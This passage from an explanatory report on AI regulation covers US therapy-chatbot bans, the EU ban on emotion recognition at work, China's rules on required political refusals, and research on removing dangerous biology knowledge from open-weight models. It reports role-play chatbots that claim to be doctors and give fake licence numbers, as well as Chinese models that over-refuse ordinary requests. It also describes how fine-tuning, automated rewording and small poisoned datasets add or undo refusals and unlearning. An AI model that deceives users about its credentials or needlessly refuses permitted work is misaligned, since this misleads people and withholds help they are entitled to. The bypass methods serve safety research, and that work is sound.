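A company that built its app for therapy is in a weaker position. It might keep the product but relabel it, calling its "AI therapist" a "wellness companion". This would deal with the rules on advertising but not with the rest of either law. A Nevada investigator could look at the instructions the company gives the model, the conversations it used for training and the questions the app asks new users. If these add up to a course of treatment, the new name does not make the app lawful. But relabelling does make the law much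 harder to enforce, because anyone can see an advertisement, while most of this other evidence is inside the company.

Role-play services, where people talk to invented characters, are harder to classify. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued one, Character.AI, over characters that posed as licensed doctors. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes how a reporter from the news organisation Spotlight PA tested other services. The reporter picked a ready-made doctor or, where necessary, typed a description to create one, then listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted.

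When a user writes a character's description, the company can argue that it never programmed the character to claim to be a doctor. The word "knowingly" in Nevada's law strengthens that argument somewhat, but less so once a state or a newspaper has told the company what its characters are doing.

Pennsylvania did not need a law on AI therapy to bring its case, because pretending to hold a medical licence was already illegal. It is unclear whether Illinois has fined anyone under its Act.

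### The ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act forbids using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It also forbids selling such systems or putting them into service for that purpose. The ban carries the same maximum fine as the one on sexual images. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include it, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

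Lawmakers doubted the science behind emotion recognition because people express emotions differently across cultures and even from one occasion to the next. They also worried about the imbalance of power, which makes it hard for an employee or a pupil to refuse.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret most of the ban broadly. A workplace can be a car, a shop floor or a video call, and the ban protects job applicants as well as staff. Relabelling an emotion as an "attitude" does not avoid the ban. A broadcaster may use AI to count how often its newsreaders smile, but not to infer that they are happy. The ban does not cover physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a haulage firm may use a system that detects when a driver is getting tired.

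The exceptions for medical and safety reasons are narrow. The Commission limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and excludes general stress monitoring and systems meant to detect burnout or depression. An autistic employee may use a system that helps them read colleagues' feelings. The safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, so an employer cannot use emotion recognition to prevent theft. An employer may measure the anxiety of someone who handles dangerous chemicals if high stress would be a specific danger, but may not use the results to assess that person's work.

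Customers get much less protection than employees. Under the AI Act, a call centre may use voice analysis to detect anger in callers but not in employees. Systems used on customers count as high-risk, which normally means extra duties, but the July 2026 amendment postponed those duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

### What the Commission expects of general-purpose providers

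The Commission generally expects providers not to release any system, including a general-purpose one, that is reasonably likely to behave or be used in a prohibited way. It also expects them to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate.

The Commission expects less of providers when a ban depends on a very specific purpose, and it gives emotion recognition as an example. A provider whose model can infer emotions may not know whether the person a user asks about is an employee, a customer or a character in a novel. It also cannot easily tell whether a medical or safety exception applies. The Commission suggests that such a provider forbid the prohibited use in its terms and explain the limits in its instructions. If the provider learns that a customer is misusing the system, it should act. A company that hosts its model might learn this through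 its own checks, though the Commission does not want those checks to become general surveillance of customers. The developer of an open-weight model can write the same terms but will rarely find out who has broken them.

This leaves most of the responsibility with the employer, who is liable even if the provider's terms never mentioned emotion recognition. That seems reasonable, because an employer knows what it is using the system for and usually has an address and assets in Europe. Its staff can also complain to the authorities, but only if they know how the system is being used. They are more likely to notice a webcam pointed at their faces than a manager typing questions into a chatbot.

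Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other trades (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Telemarketing firms are an obvious place to look for emotion recognition because they record calls all day, though the AI Act's ban on manipulation is also relevant to them.

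### The manager with the transcripts

Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban on emotion recognition at work does not apply to a call-centre manager who pastes a week of transcripts into a general chatbot and asks which members of staff sound angry. The ban appears to cover this request because the manager is asking about employees' emotions at work and has no medical or safety reason for doing so.

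The Commission reads the ban in Article 5(1)(f) as covering only emotion inference from biometric data, although the article itself does not state that limit. The limit comes from the AI Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system", which the Commission applies to the ban for consistency. Biometric data is obtained by technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as the face, the voice or the rhythm of typing. The Commission's example of a lawful system assesses the tone of a written article, which is some way from judging staff. But the Commission places all emotion inference without biometric data outside the ban, and that would include inference from a transcript, which contains only words. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis of the guidelines, also concludes that the ban does not cover inferring emotions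 from written text.

If the manager uploads the recordings instead and the model judges anger from the voices, the ban applies. The Commission's list of forbidden uses includes a call centre that tracks its employees' anger with webcams and voice recognition.

A transcript in which the software has marked where someone raised their voice falls between these cases. Detecting a raised voice is lawful by itself, but inferring an emotion from it is not, so the ban would probably apply to the manager if a chatbot relied on those marks. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers a tool that is sold for transcribing meetings but can also infer emotions.

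The manager could also lawfully ask which *customers* were angry, even with the recordings. But both voices are on the same recording, and a system that detects one person's anger may well detect the other's. In the Commission's example of cameras that look for suspicious customers, the business must make sure that it is not tracking employees, but the guidelines give little detail on how to do this.

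A court might not accept the Commission's biometric limit. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. One argument against the limit is that legislators had a defined term that included the biometric condition but used different words for the ban. Another is that employees are no more able to object when their employer's software analyses their words instead of biometric data. In support of the limit, bans with such high fines should be read narrowly, and the scientific doubts behind this one mainly concern faces and voices. Managers have also always been able to read a transcript and form a view of someone's emotions. The Commission's reading seems slightly better, and a large fine for an employer who followed it seems very unlikely.

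Data protection law may still stop the manager. In 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, by using AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls. It ordered the bank to stop. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and did not explicitly classify it as biometric. Transcripts of what identifiable employees say are also personal data, so a regulator could apply similar reasoning to them.

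### Does the activity just move elsewhere?

Critics can argue that these bans achieve little because people switch to a product without the forbidden label. Someone who would have used a therapy app confides in a general assistant instead, and a manager who would have analyzed employees' voices for emotion analyzes transcripts.

In the case of therapy, the switch might leave people worse off. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that the law could deny residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. How much they would lose depends on how good each product is. But neither Nevada nor Illinois lets a company win approval by testing its product in clinical trials. A company that ran such trials and honestly said so still could not offer the product as a therapist, while a general assistant that nobody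 has tested for therapy stays on sale.

Supporters of the Illinois law were worried about a different harm. In Illinois House Democrats' *Rep Barbara Hernandez backs AI healthcare reform bill* (2025), Hernandez compared AI therapy to having a stomach problem diagnosed by someone pretending to have medical training, or by a chatbot imitating a doctor. On this view, the main problem is deception, since a frightened person trusts the answer because of a qualification that doesn't exist. Ruttenberg (2026), in *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, wants every state to follow Pennsylvania for much the same reason. A ban on false claims is also unusually easy to check, as one conversation in which a chatbot invents a licence number is enough to prove a violation.

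The bans probably have their greatest effect on professionals and institutions. Most therapists will obey without being inspected, because they could lose their licence, which may be worth far more than a $10,000 penalty. Most public schools and large employers will obey too. People also have the least choice in these settings. An adult can close a chatbot, but a pupil cannot easily refuse the counsellor the school provides, and an employee cannot switch off the software that listens to every call. If the bans keep AI out of these settings, they will have prevented something important, even if private use continues unchanged.

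The therapy bans do much less about bad advice. If a general assistant that has never claimed to be a therapist gives a suicidal user dangerous advice, the Illinois and Nevada laws probably don't apply. Some states address this problem with rules on what a chatbot must do. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a tally published by an app company, lists twelve laws in eleven states that require companion chatbots to refer users in crisis to help and to disclose that they are AI. A company can't escape such a duty just by dropping the word "therapy". If most people in distress already confide in general assistants, the therapy bans affect only a minority of the conversations that worried legislators.

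The objection is stronger for emotion recognition. An employer can learn much about who is angry from transcripts, and a short program could send every call's transcript to a general model overnight without anyone having to paste it in. The ban still removes the analysis of faces and voices, which is more intrusive and has weaker scientific support. But an employee whose annual review mentions an angry manner will care little whether the software analyzed their voice or their words.

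## Political content in China: required refusals and models that anyone can retrain

China's rules on generative AI forbid certain outputs whatever a product is for, unlike the bans on AI therapy and emotion recognition, which depend on the product's purpose. The rules are the largest attempt by any state to stop general-purpose models from producing particular content. Since August 2023, a chatbot open to the Chinese public may not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. But several of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so people abroad can download them and train the refusals away.

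### Registration before launch

China's rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Pan and Xu summarise the main provisions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and lists the forbidden content. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it opens to the public. Article 21 applies penalties from existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data, to violations of the Measures.

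Providers registered 238 services in 2024. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an analysis by CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, reports that the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps by November 2025. The regulator also checks models after launch. Pan and Xu cite a report that the regulator's teams audited how models answer politically sensitive questions. During a 2025 campaign, the regulator announced that Baichuan had dropped questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of political and pornographic content.

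China's older internet censorship works in much the same way. Companies remove content day to day, and the regulator can fine or close those that fail to. China has also blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, which makes it harder for users to switch to a foreign service.

### A test with pass marks

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets numerical targets for how well a company's model must behave if the company wants to register. A fuller national standard with the same targets, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It comes from China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC), and companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba helped draft it.

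Both documents list 31 risks. Eight come under violations of socialist values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harm to the national image. The other 23 are nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations such as copyright infringement, seven violations of personal rights such as defamation, and two kinds of unreliable answer in sensitive services such as medical advice. Much of this would be unremarkable in other countries, but the political entries are very broad, and one covers any other content Chinese law prohibits. The rules are therefore a class ban, and a company has to guess what they cover.

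The company prepares three banks of test questions and updates them at least monthly.

| What the test measures | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% safe |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

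The limit on needless refusals stops a company from passing with a model that declines everything. The questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a model that refused every question about China would also fail.

A model can also pass with 100 unsafe answers to 1,000 questions, so China does not require forbidden output to be impossible to get. The 2024 document lets a company test itself if senior managers sign the report, and lets it explain any requirement it has missed. A company that tests itself can choose easy questions, which is presumably one reason the regulator carries out audits. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the SAMR and SAC standard, says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

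### What the models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the five foreign models refused at most 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese model with the lowest rate, ChatGLM, dated from before the Interim Measures took effect, which is consistent with the rules having caused the refusals. But ChatGLM also had academic origins, and Pan and Xu warn that their comparison cannot prove the cause.

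Counting only refusals understates the restriction, because a model can also give a false answer. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models.

In a more precise experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China and 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy. American models showed a smaller gap, refusing 23 percent of the requests set in China and none of the others. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed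 the user to official channels.

The Chinese models were especially likely to refuse requests to mobilise people. Across all the settings, they refused 54 percent of these requests even when the aim was to support the government. This looks like over-blocking even by China's own standard, under which providers should answer everything except obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content. The 5 percent limit probably doesn't catch this over-blocking because companies choose the test questions.

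Some refusals have little to do with politics. DeepSeek declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) found that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 ordinary questions about companies' annual reports when he sent them directly to Moonshot, but answered all of them when he sent them to Moonshot through an intermediary.

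Companies may train their models to refuse too much because a forbidden answer can do the company more harm than a needless refusal. Liu and colleagues consider this plausible but cannot separate it from the effects of training data or other safety training. They can largely rule out that the models don't understand the difference between criticism and organising, because three of the four Chinese models agreed to sort the requests into those categories and recognised political criticism as not mobilising anyone 95 percent of the time.

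### Where the restriction sits

The Chinese standards call for restrictions at three stages. Before training, a provider must reject any data source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", and filter what remains. During training, it must treat safe output as a main measure of quality, which in practice encourages refusal training. Once the service is running, the provider must use keyword lists and other filters to screen what users type, and suspend users who keep entering forbidden material. The TC260 document sets the limit at three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day, while the national standard lets the provider choose the limit.

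Under a definition in both documents, the test for safe answers applies to what the model produces before any further processing, so a company can't pass by putting a good output filter on an unrestricted model. It has to build some of the restriction into the weights, and that part remains when it publishes them. The effect on open-weight models seems to be a side effect of the test, since the standards impose duties on companies that offer a service, not on people who download a model.

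Someone who tests only the company's online service often cannot tell whether the weights or a filter caused a refusal, because an ordinary apology could come from either. Error messages sometimes point to a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics through DeepSeek's own service, and some requests returned the message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports server errors from Alibaba's Qwen3 Max on sensitive questions, which suggests that a filter stopped the questions before they reached the model.

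### The same model online and as a download

Researchers can separate the effect of the weights from that of the filter by running the downloaded model on their own computers. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions in English that DeepSeek-R1 censored and three American models did not treat as harmful. When they put these questions to a downloaded copy of QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, it clearly refused only 13. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's official website, although Naseh and colleagues give no figure. Most of QwQ's restriction therefore seems to have been in the hosted service, which anyone with the weights can avoid.

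DeepSeek-R1 censored its answers even when run on a private computer. Naseh and colleagues believe it was the first model to do this. They wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored its answers to every question on 66 of the topics. It rarely refused openly. In 97 percent of the censored answers in the main collection, it gave a stock reply favourable to China. Yet it showed no sign of restriction when summarising and translating articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet.

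DeepSeek's other models were much less strict. DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored about 13 percent of the 10,030 questions. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output each censored 0.3 percent or less. The comparison exaggerates R1's relative strictness because the researchers chose questions that R1 censored. It still shows that a company can meet the same national rules with very different amounts of restriction in the weights.

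### R1 1776 and other retrained models

In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer political questions. It was the first well-known case of an outside company undoing a Chinese model's restrictions. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and built a training set of 40,000 prompts. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to R1 1776 and found no censored answers.

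The retraining may have made the answers less accurate. Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776 with the original R1 on 600 questions, after bypassing the original's restrictions. One AI judge preferred the original for factual accuracy in 58 percent of cases, and another did in 62.5 percent. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. This is only modest evidence of damage, because AI judges make mistakes and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's work with their own method.

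Some of the restriction also came back when the model was compressed. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. At full precision, it refused none of ten groups of topics, but a compressed version, which stores each weight less exactly to save memory, refused all ten. Perplexity's own service had been running the compressed version, and the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The retraining had apparently suppressed the old refusals without fully erasing them, just as refusal training suppresses a capability.

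The results of tests for remaining censorship depend heavily on the questions asked. Naseh and colleagues used a fixed list of questions and found almost no censorship in DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter version of R1. Rager and colleagues had the same model suggest topics it might refuse, and found that it refused topics such as Taiwan, human rights and censorship. A company that checks a retrained model against one fixed list could easily miss censorship of topics that aren't on it.

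Other groups have altered R1 too, including one described in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that reported removing the refusals while largely keeping the model's scores on standard tests. Retraining a model of R1's size is expensive, and Naseh and colleagues say it is beyond an academic budget, but only one organisation has to pay for it. Once Perplexity had published its version, anyone could download it without repeating the work.

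Adding a restriction can also take little training data. When Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan, it censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also began to censor Chinese topics that the 30 examples had not covered. This is another reason to expect over-blocking when a company trains a model to avoid a subject.

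Retraining a Chinese model to answer does not remove every influence of the Chinese state. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, found that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reported this pattern for two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus. American companies train their models on Chinese text that the state has already shaped, even though China's AI rules do not govern that training.

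### Control inside China and beyond it

Within China, the regulator has strong control over hosted services. It decides which may open, audits them and can punish the companies that run them, but this does not make the restrictions hard to break. Liu and colleagues tested a separate set of requests, such as for help with rigging elections or suppressing opponents. After automated rewording, Chinese models answered 74.5 percent of the requests they had at first refused in English. Liu and colleagues call this result preliminary.

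That figure probably overstates what an ordinary user in China could do. The program could make up to 64 attempts at each request, and a person who tried that on a public chatbot might soon lose their account. Pan and Xu also saw Baidu's Ernie Bot end a conversation and delete it from the user's history. Liu and colleagues compare such restrictions to earlier Chinese internet censorship, which kept many people from forbidden material by making it tiresome to reach.

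China's control is weaker when the model runs on the user's own device. The national standard requires companies that sell such products to include a keyword filter, keep safety logs and send updates when the device goes online. These rules can work for a phone maker's assistant, but they do little to stop a hobbyist in China from downloading a retrained model and running it without these safeguards. The hobbyist would still need suitable hardware and some technical skill.

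China hardly tries to control models' answers abroad. The TC260 document covers services offered to the public in mainland China, so an American company that retrains R1 for Americans does not break its rules. An essay about Tiananmen read in the United States also does little to threaten the Chinese government's control of what people in China read. R1 1776 is therefore weak evidence that China's ban has failed. It would be stronger evidence if China wanted to prevent the output everywhere, as a government might with sexual images of real people.

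The restrictions can also spread abroad without any order from Beijing. Pan and Xu warn that foreign companies that build products on Chinese models may pass on Chinese censorship, perhaps without noticing. These companies could retrain the models, but a shop that wants a customer service chatbot has little reason to pay for it.

The main objection to the rules is that they are political censorship. Pan and Xu argue that people who know little about a subject lose the most, because they ask in order to learn. An apology or a false answer also hides the suppression better than a blocked web page does. These are strong reasons to oppose the rules, but they do not show that China can't enforce them. If anything, the breadth of the ban helps the regulator, because a company that is unsure what is banned will usually refuse more than the rules require. Liu and colleagues note that this caution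 also hurts the government, since officials learn about local failures from the criticism they allow.

### American companies that use Chinese models

American companies now build many products on Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), an article on the news site The Record, describes a report by the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees. The report found that start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Its examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

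This makes substitution a problem for American lawmakers as well. If Congress required American developers to train their models to refuse certain requests, a company that disliked the rule, or whose customers did, could build its product on a Chinese model instead. That model would have been trained to address China's list of risks, which might not include the one that concerned Congress, and an American regulator would have little power over its developer.

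China has tried to prevent the same kind of substitution. Under the TC260 document, a provider that builds its service on another company's model must choose one that the developer has registered with the authorities. An American version of this rule would need a list of approved models, a large step for a country that does not license chatbots.

The committee chairs recommend the narrower step of barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while building up American open models. Another option is to place the duty on whoever offers the finished product, as the EU does with its ban on sexual images. An American company would then have to add the missing safeguard whichever model it used. This rule would cover firms like Airbnb, which have offices and assets in the United States, but not a person who runs a Chinese model at home.

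## Removing dangerous biology knowledge from models that anyone can download

Perplexity could retrain DeepSeek-R1 to discuss Tiananmen partly because the model already contained a good deal of information about it. The risk that retraining will undo a restriction matters much more when the subject is how to make a virus more dangerous. The developer of an open-weight model cannot block requests or close accounts after release, so the surest way to keep such knowledge from users is to release a model without it. Researchers have tried to erase the knowledge from finished models, which is called unlearning, and to keep it out by filtering the training data.

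### Why refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

In pre-training, a model is trained on virology papers among other texts, and its weights encode some of what the papers contain. Refusal training then adjusts the weights, using examples of dangerous questions paired with refusals, until the model is likely to refuse such questions. This doesn't reward the model for forgetting the facts. The model only has to recognise the kind of question, which takes a much smaller change than erasing the facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who call the result of such fine-tuning a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain underneath.

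Further fine-tuning can undo safety training. Lermen and colleagues did this to a large Llama model for under $200. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) concludes from research on such attacks that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. Models do not store dangerous biology separately from school biology, so there is no obvious part to remove.

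### Unlearning

Researchers first developed unlearning to protect privacy and copyright, for example by making a model forget one person's data. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said that unlearning a dangerous capability should leave the model unable to show the unwanted behaviour, even when people try to extract the knowledge, ask in a foreign language or fine-tune the model a little. It warned that unlearning methods often failed to do this reliably.

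Most methods need two collections of text. The forget set covers the subject to remove, such as papers on virology, and the retain set covers what the model should keep, such as general Wikipedia articles. If θ stands for the model's weights, the method searches for the weights that minimise

F(θ) + α · R(θ)

F is small when the model does badly on the forget set, R is small when the model still works normally on the retain set, and the number α sets the balance between them.

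The simplest choice for F is the negative of the model's prediction error on the forget set, so that minimising F raises the error. Doing this without R severely damages the model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried this on biology in three recent open-weight models, and all three fell to roughly the level of guessing on a test of general knowledge.

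A better-known method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal activity instead. Let h(θ) be the list of numbers that one chosen layer computes as the model reads a token (a word or part of a word), and let h₀ be the same list in the original model. RMU uses

F(θ) = the average of ‖h(θ) − c · u‖² over the forget set

R(θ) = the average of ‖h(θ) − h₀‖² over the retain set

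where ‖ ‖² is a squared distance, u is a random direction and c sets how far to push. Minimising F drives the activity on virology text towards a meaningless pattern, so later layers have little to work with when someone asks about viruses. R keeps the activity on other text close to what it was.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version of this method and the test that most later studies use, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but safe to publish. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25 percent. The first version had 4,157 questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. The later version has about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026).

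The test measures only knowledge close to the dangerous material, so Li and colleagues checked it against 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to release. Two models scored about as well on these questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

Unlearning cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, from 65.5 to 29.3 percent. Its general knowledge score fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. But the model lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which a student might reasonably ask about. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to other skills.

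At first the removal looked robust. An automated attack got the answers out of the original version of another model in fewer than 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. But the experiment used only one question from each of two subjects and did not involve fine-tuning.

Six months later, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reported that fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples could restore most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had supposedly removed. Ten examples on another subject cannot teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Łucki and colleagues questioned whether unlearning had any advantage over ordinary safety training. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) cites several studies with similar findings, and adds that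 the more robust methods developed in response make training less efficient or stable, or worsen the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

Newer models have the same problem. Jin and colleagues used RMU to lower the biology score of Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model, from 83.2 to 44.1 percent. Fine-tuning it on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life science material removed, then raised the score to 78.3 percent.

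### Low scores and absent knowledge

A low score on WMDP does not show whether a model never learned the subject or something stops it from using what it learned. The test can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the biology questions. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 questions. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

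There is also a mathematical reason why a low score at release says little about what happens later. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), S is the model's score on the forbidden subject, and a user trains the model for one small step of size η on new material. For small steps, the rise in S is at most about

η · L · ‖g‖

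Here g is the part of the training signal that acts on the weights relevant to the subject, and L limits how sharply S can respond to a change in the weights. The formula does not include the starting value of S, so two models that give identical answers at release can learn the forbidden subject at very different speeds.

A better test is to retrain the model on the subject and compare it with a model that was never trained on it. If both need about the same amount of training, the removal worked about as well as leaving the subject out from the start. RMU does poorly on this test. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and measured how much biology text each one needed to match a normally trained model. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens, while a model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million.

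### Leaving the material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most thorough test of data filtering on biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models were trained on unfiltered text, and others only on text that had passed a filter.

The filter first searched each document for terms that another AI model had collected from 24,453 papers related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 percent of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier then checked whether the rest were actually about the unwanted subject. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

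In their strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged. These made up 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. Many of them were not dangerous, because a search for words like "pathogen" also flags plenty of harmless medical writing.

Even so, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on common sense, reading comprehension and subjects other than biology. On the harder version of the biology test, they did no better than guessing. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid circuit breaking,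 a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal activity much as RMU does.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large amount, because anyone who can run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. Their own attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. Based on what WMDP cost, they suggest that a suitable collection could require tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. That seems plausible for someone working alone, but they did not test how much material an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

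The researchers also tried to make the filtered models more robust by training them on false biology documents. This failed, and often raised the models' test scores. The documents may have made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

Filtering training data keeps certain facts out of a model, but the model can still use those facts if a prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested models with and without the summaries. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking made models worse at using it, so filtering and circuit breaking worked better together, but no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the summary supplied.

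This limit matters because many AI products can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the facts without the model, so the model may add little. That argument is fair for simple facts but less convincing for a technical paper that the user cannot follow, since the model might explain it. Their experiment cannot settle how much such explanations would help, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary.

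### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents also misses dangerous passages in documents that are otherwise harmless. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training data. They therefore filtered individual tokens. They used a classifier to mark tokens about the unwanted subject, then either prevented the model from learning from those tokens or replaced them with a blank marker.

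Their models were too small to show signs of dangerous skills, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to keep knowledge of biology. With the blank marker, the largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. On two medical exams, the token-filtered models scored close to chance, and one of the filtered models wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

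The factor of 7,000 is how much the filter slowed learning during pre-training, and an attacker would not have to make up all of that. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers, the model with blanked tokens needed 13 times as much text as an RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much, a much smaller advantage over RMU than Shilov and colleagues found for biology. Medicine may be harder to filter by document because so many articles on other subjects mention it.

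Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse questions about the filtered subject. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. It probably only had to detect unfamiliar words. The document-filtered model was much less selective and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

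### Confining the knowledge to parts that can be cut out

Any filter depends on labels, and labels are often wrong. Shilov and colleagues note that when a classifier from *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98 percent of hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Their method trains the model on the unwanted text but controls where in the model the knowledge is stored. They reserve a small share of the weights in each layer, and text labelled as biology can change only those weights. For some of the other text, they switch the reserved weights off so that the model learns to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

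The main advantage is that what the model learns from unlabeled biology text also tends to be stored in the reserved parts, because the model already uses them for biology. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model, with 64 million parameters, which they trained on children's stories in English and Spanish with the aim of removing its knowledge of Spanish. Even when the labels missed up to 40 percent of the Spanish text, the rest of the model learned no more from the missed text than an ordinarily trained model would learn from about 2 percent of it.

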